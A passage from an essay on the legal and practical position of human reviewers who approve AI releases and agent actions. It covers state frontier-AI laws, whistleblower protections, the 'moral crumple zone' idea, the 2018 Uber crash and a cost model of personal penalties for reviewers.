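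American states have focused on the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, allows 72 hours for incident reports, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

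A million dollars is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. A fine that small is unlikely to change a launch decision by itself, but the publicity or a lawsuit based on the same facts might. The Illinois audits could matter more to individual reviewers, because an outsider will check whether the company followed its own rules. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the audits may have the same problem as those of the factories in Gujarat.

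California's whistleblower protection is the provision that applies most directly to reviewers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes many release reviewers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. In the threshold model, this lowers a reviewer's personal risk from refusing approval, while fines on the company do little to raise their personal risk from granting it. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on the list of protected recipients, so an employee who reports a concern there may not be covered.

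### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives one reason for caution about making reviewers personally liable by law. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if they had little control over what it did, and that this protects the system and the company behind it.

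In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone, but they also criticised Uber for its supervision of drivers and its lack of safeguards against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The risk of killing someone and being prosecuted had not kept the driver's eyes on the road. Based on research on vigilance, we would expect this kind of lapse from someone monitoring a system that nearly always works.

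Personal penalties could also drive away good reviewers. Suppose someone reviews 50,000 requests a year, 50 of them unsafe. They check every request and catch 70% of the unsafe ones, but miss 15. If the employer traces a fifth of those misses to the reviewer and charges $10,000 for each, this conscientious reviewer loses $30,000 a year on average. They would want that much in extra pay or a different job. The people most willing to stay might be those who underestimate how often they miss things, as many of the students in Nairobi did. Those who understand the risk may protect themselves by blocking anything unfamiliar.

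This objection is much weaker against penalties for failing to review a request than against penalties for bad outcomes, because reviewers can open every file even though they can't guarantee to catch every unsafe request. Rewards for catching unsafe requests planted as tests also avoid most of the problem, since a reviewer who honestly misses one loses a bonus and not part of their salary.

The conditions listed in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* could help decide when it is fair to blame a reviewer. They include enough skill to do the task without the AI, more time than a competent person needs, and the relevant evidence at the moment of decision. If there isn't enough time, the action shouldn't depend on human approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds the authority to stop an agent or undo what it has done. If an employer gave a reviewer 200 prompts a day, a one-line summary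 of each and no power to stop the agent, fining the reviewer would be hard to justify and probably wouldn't work.
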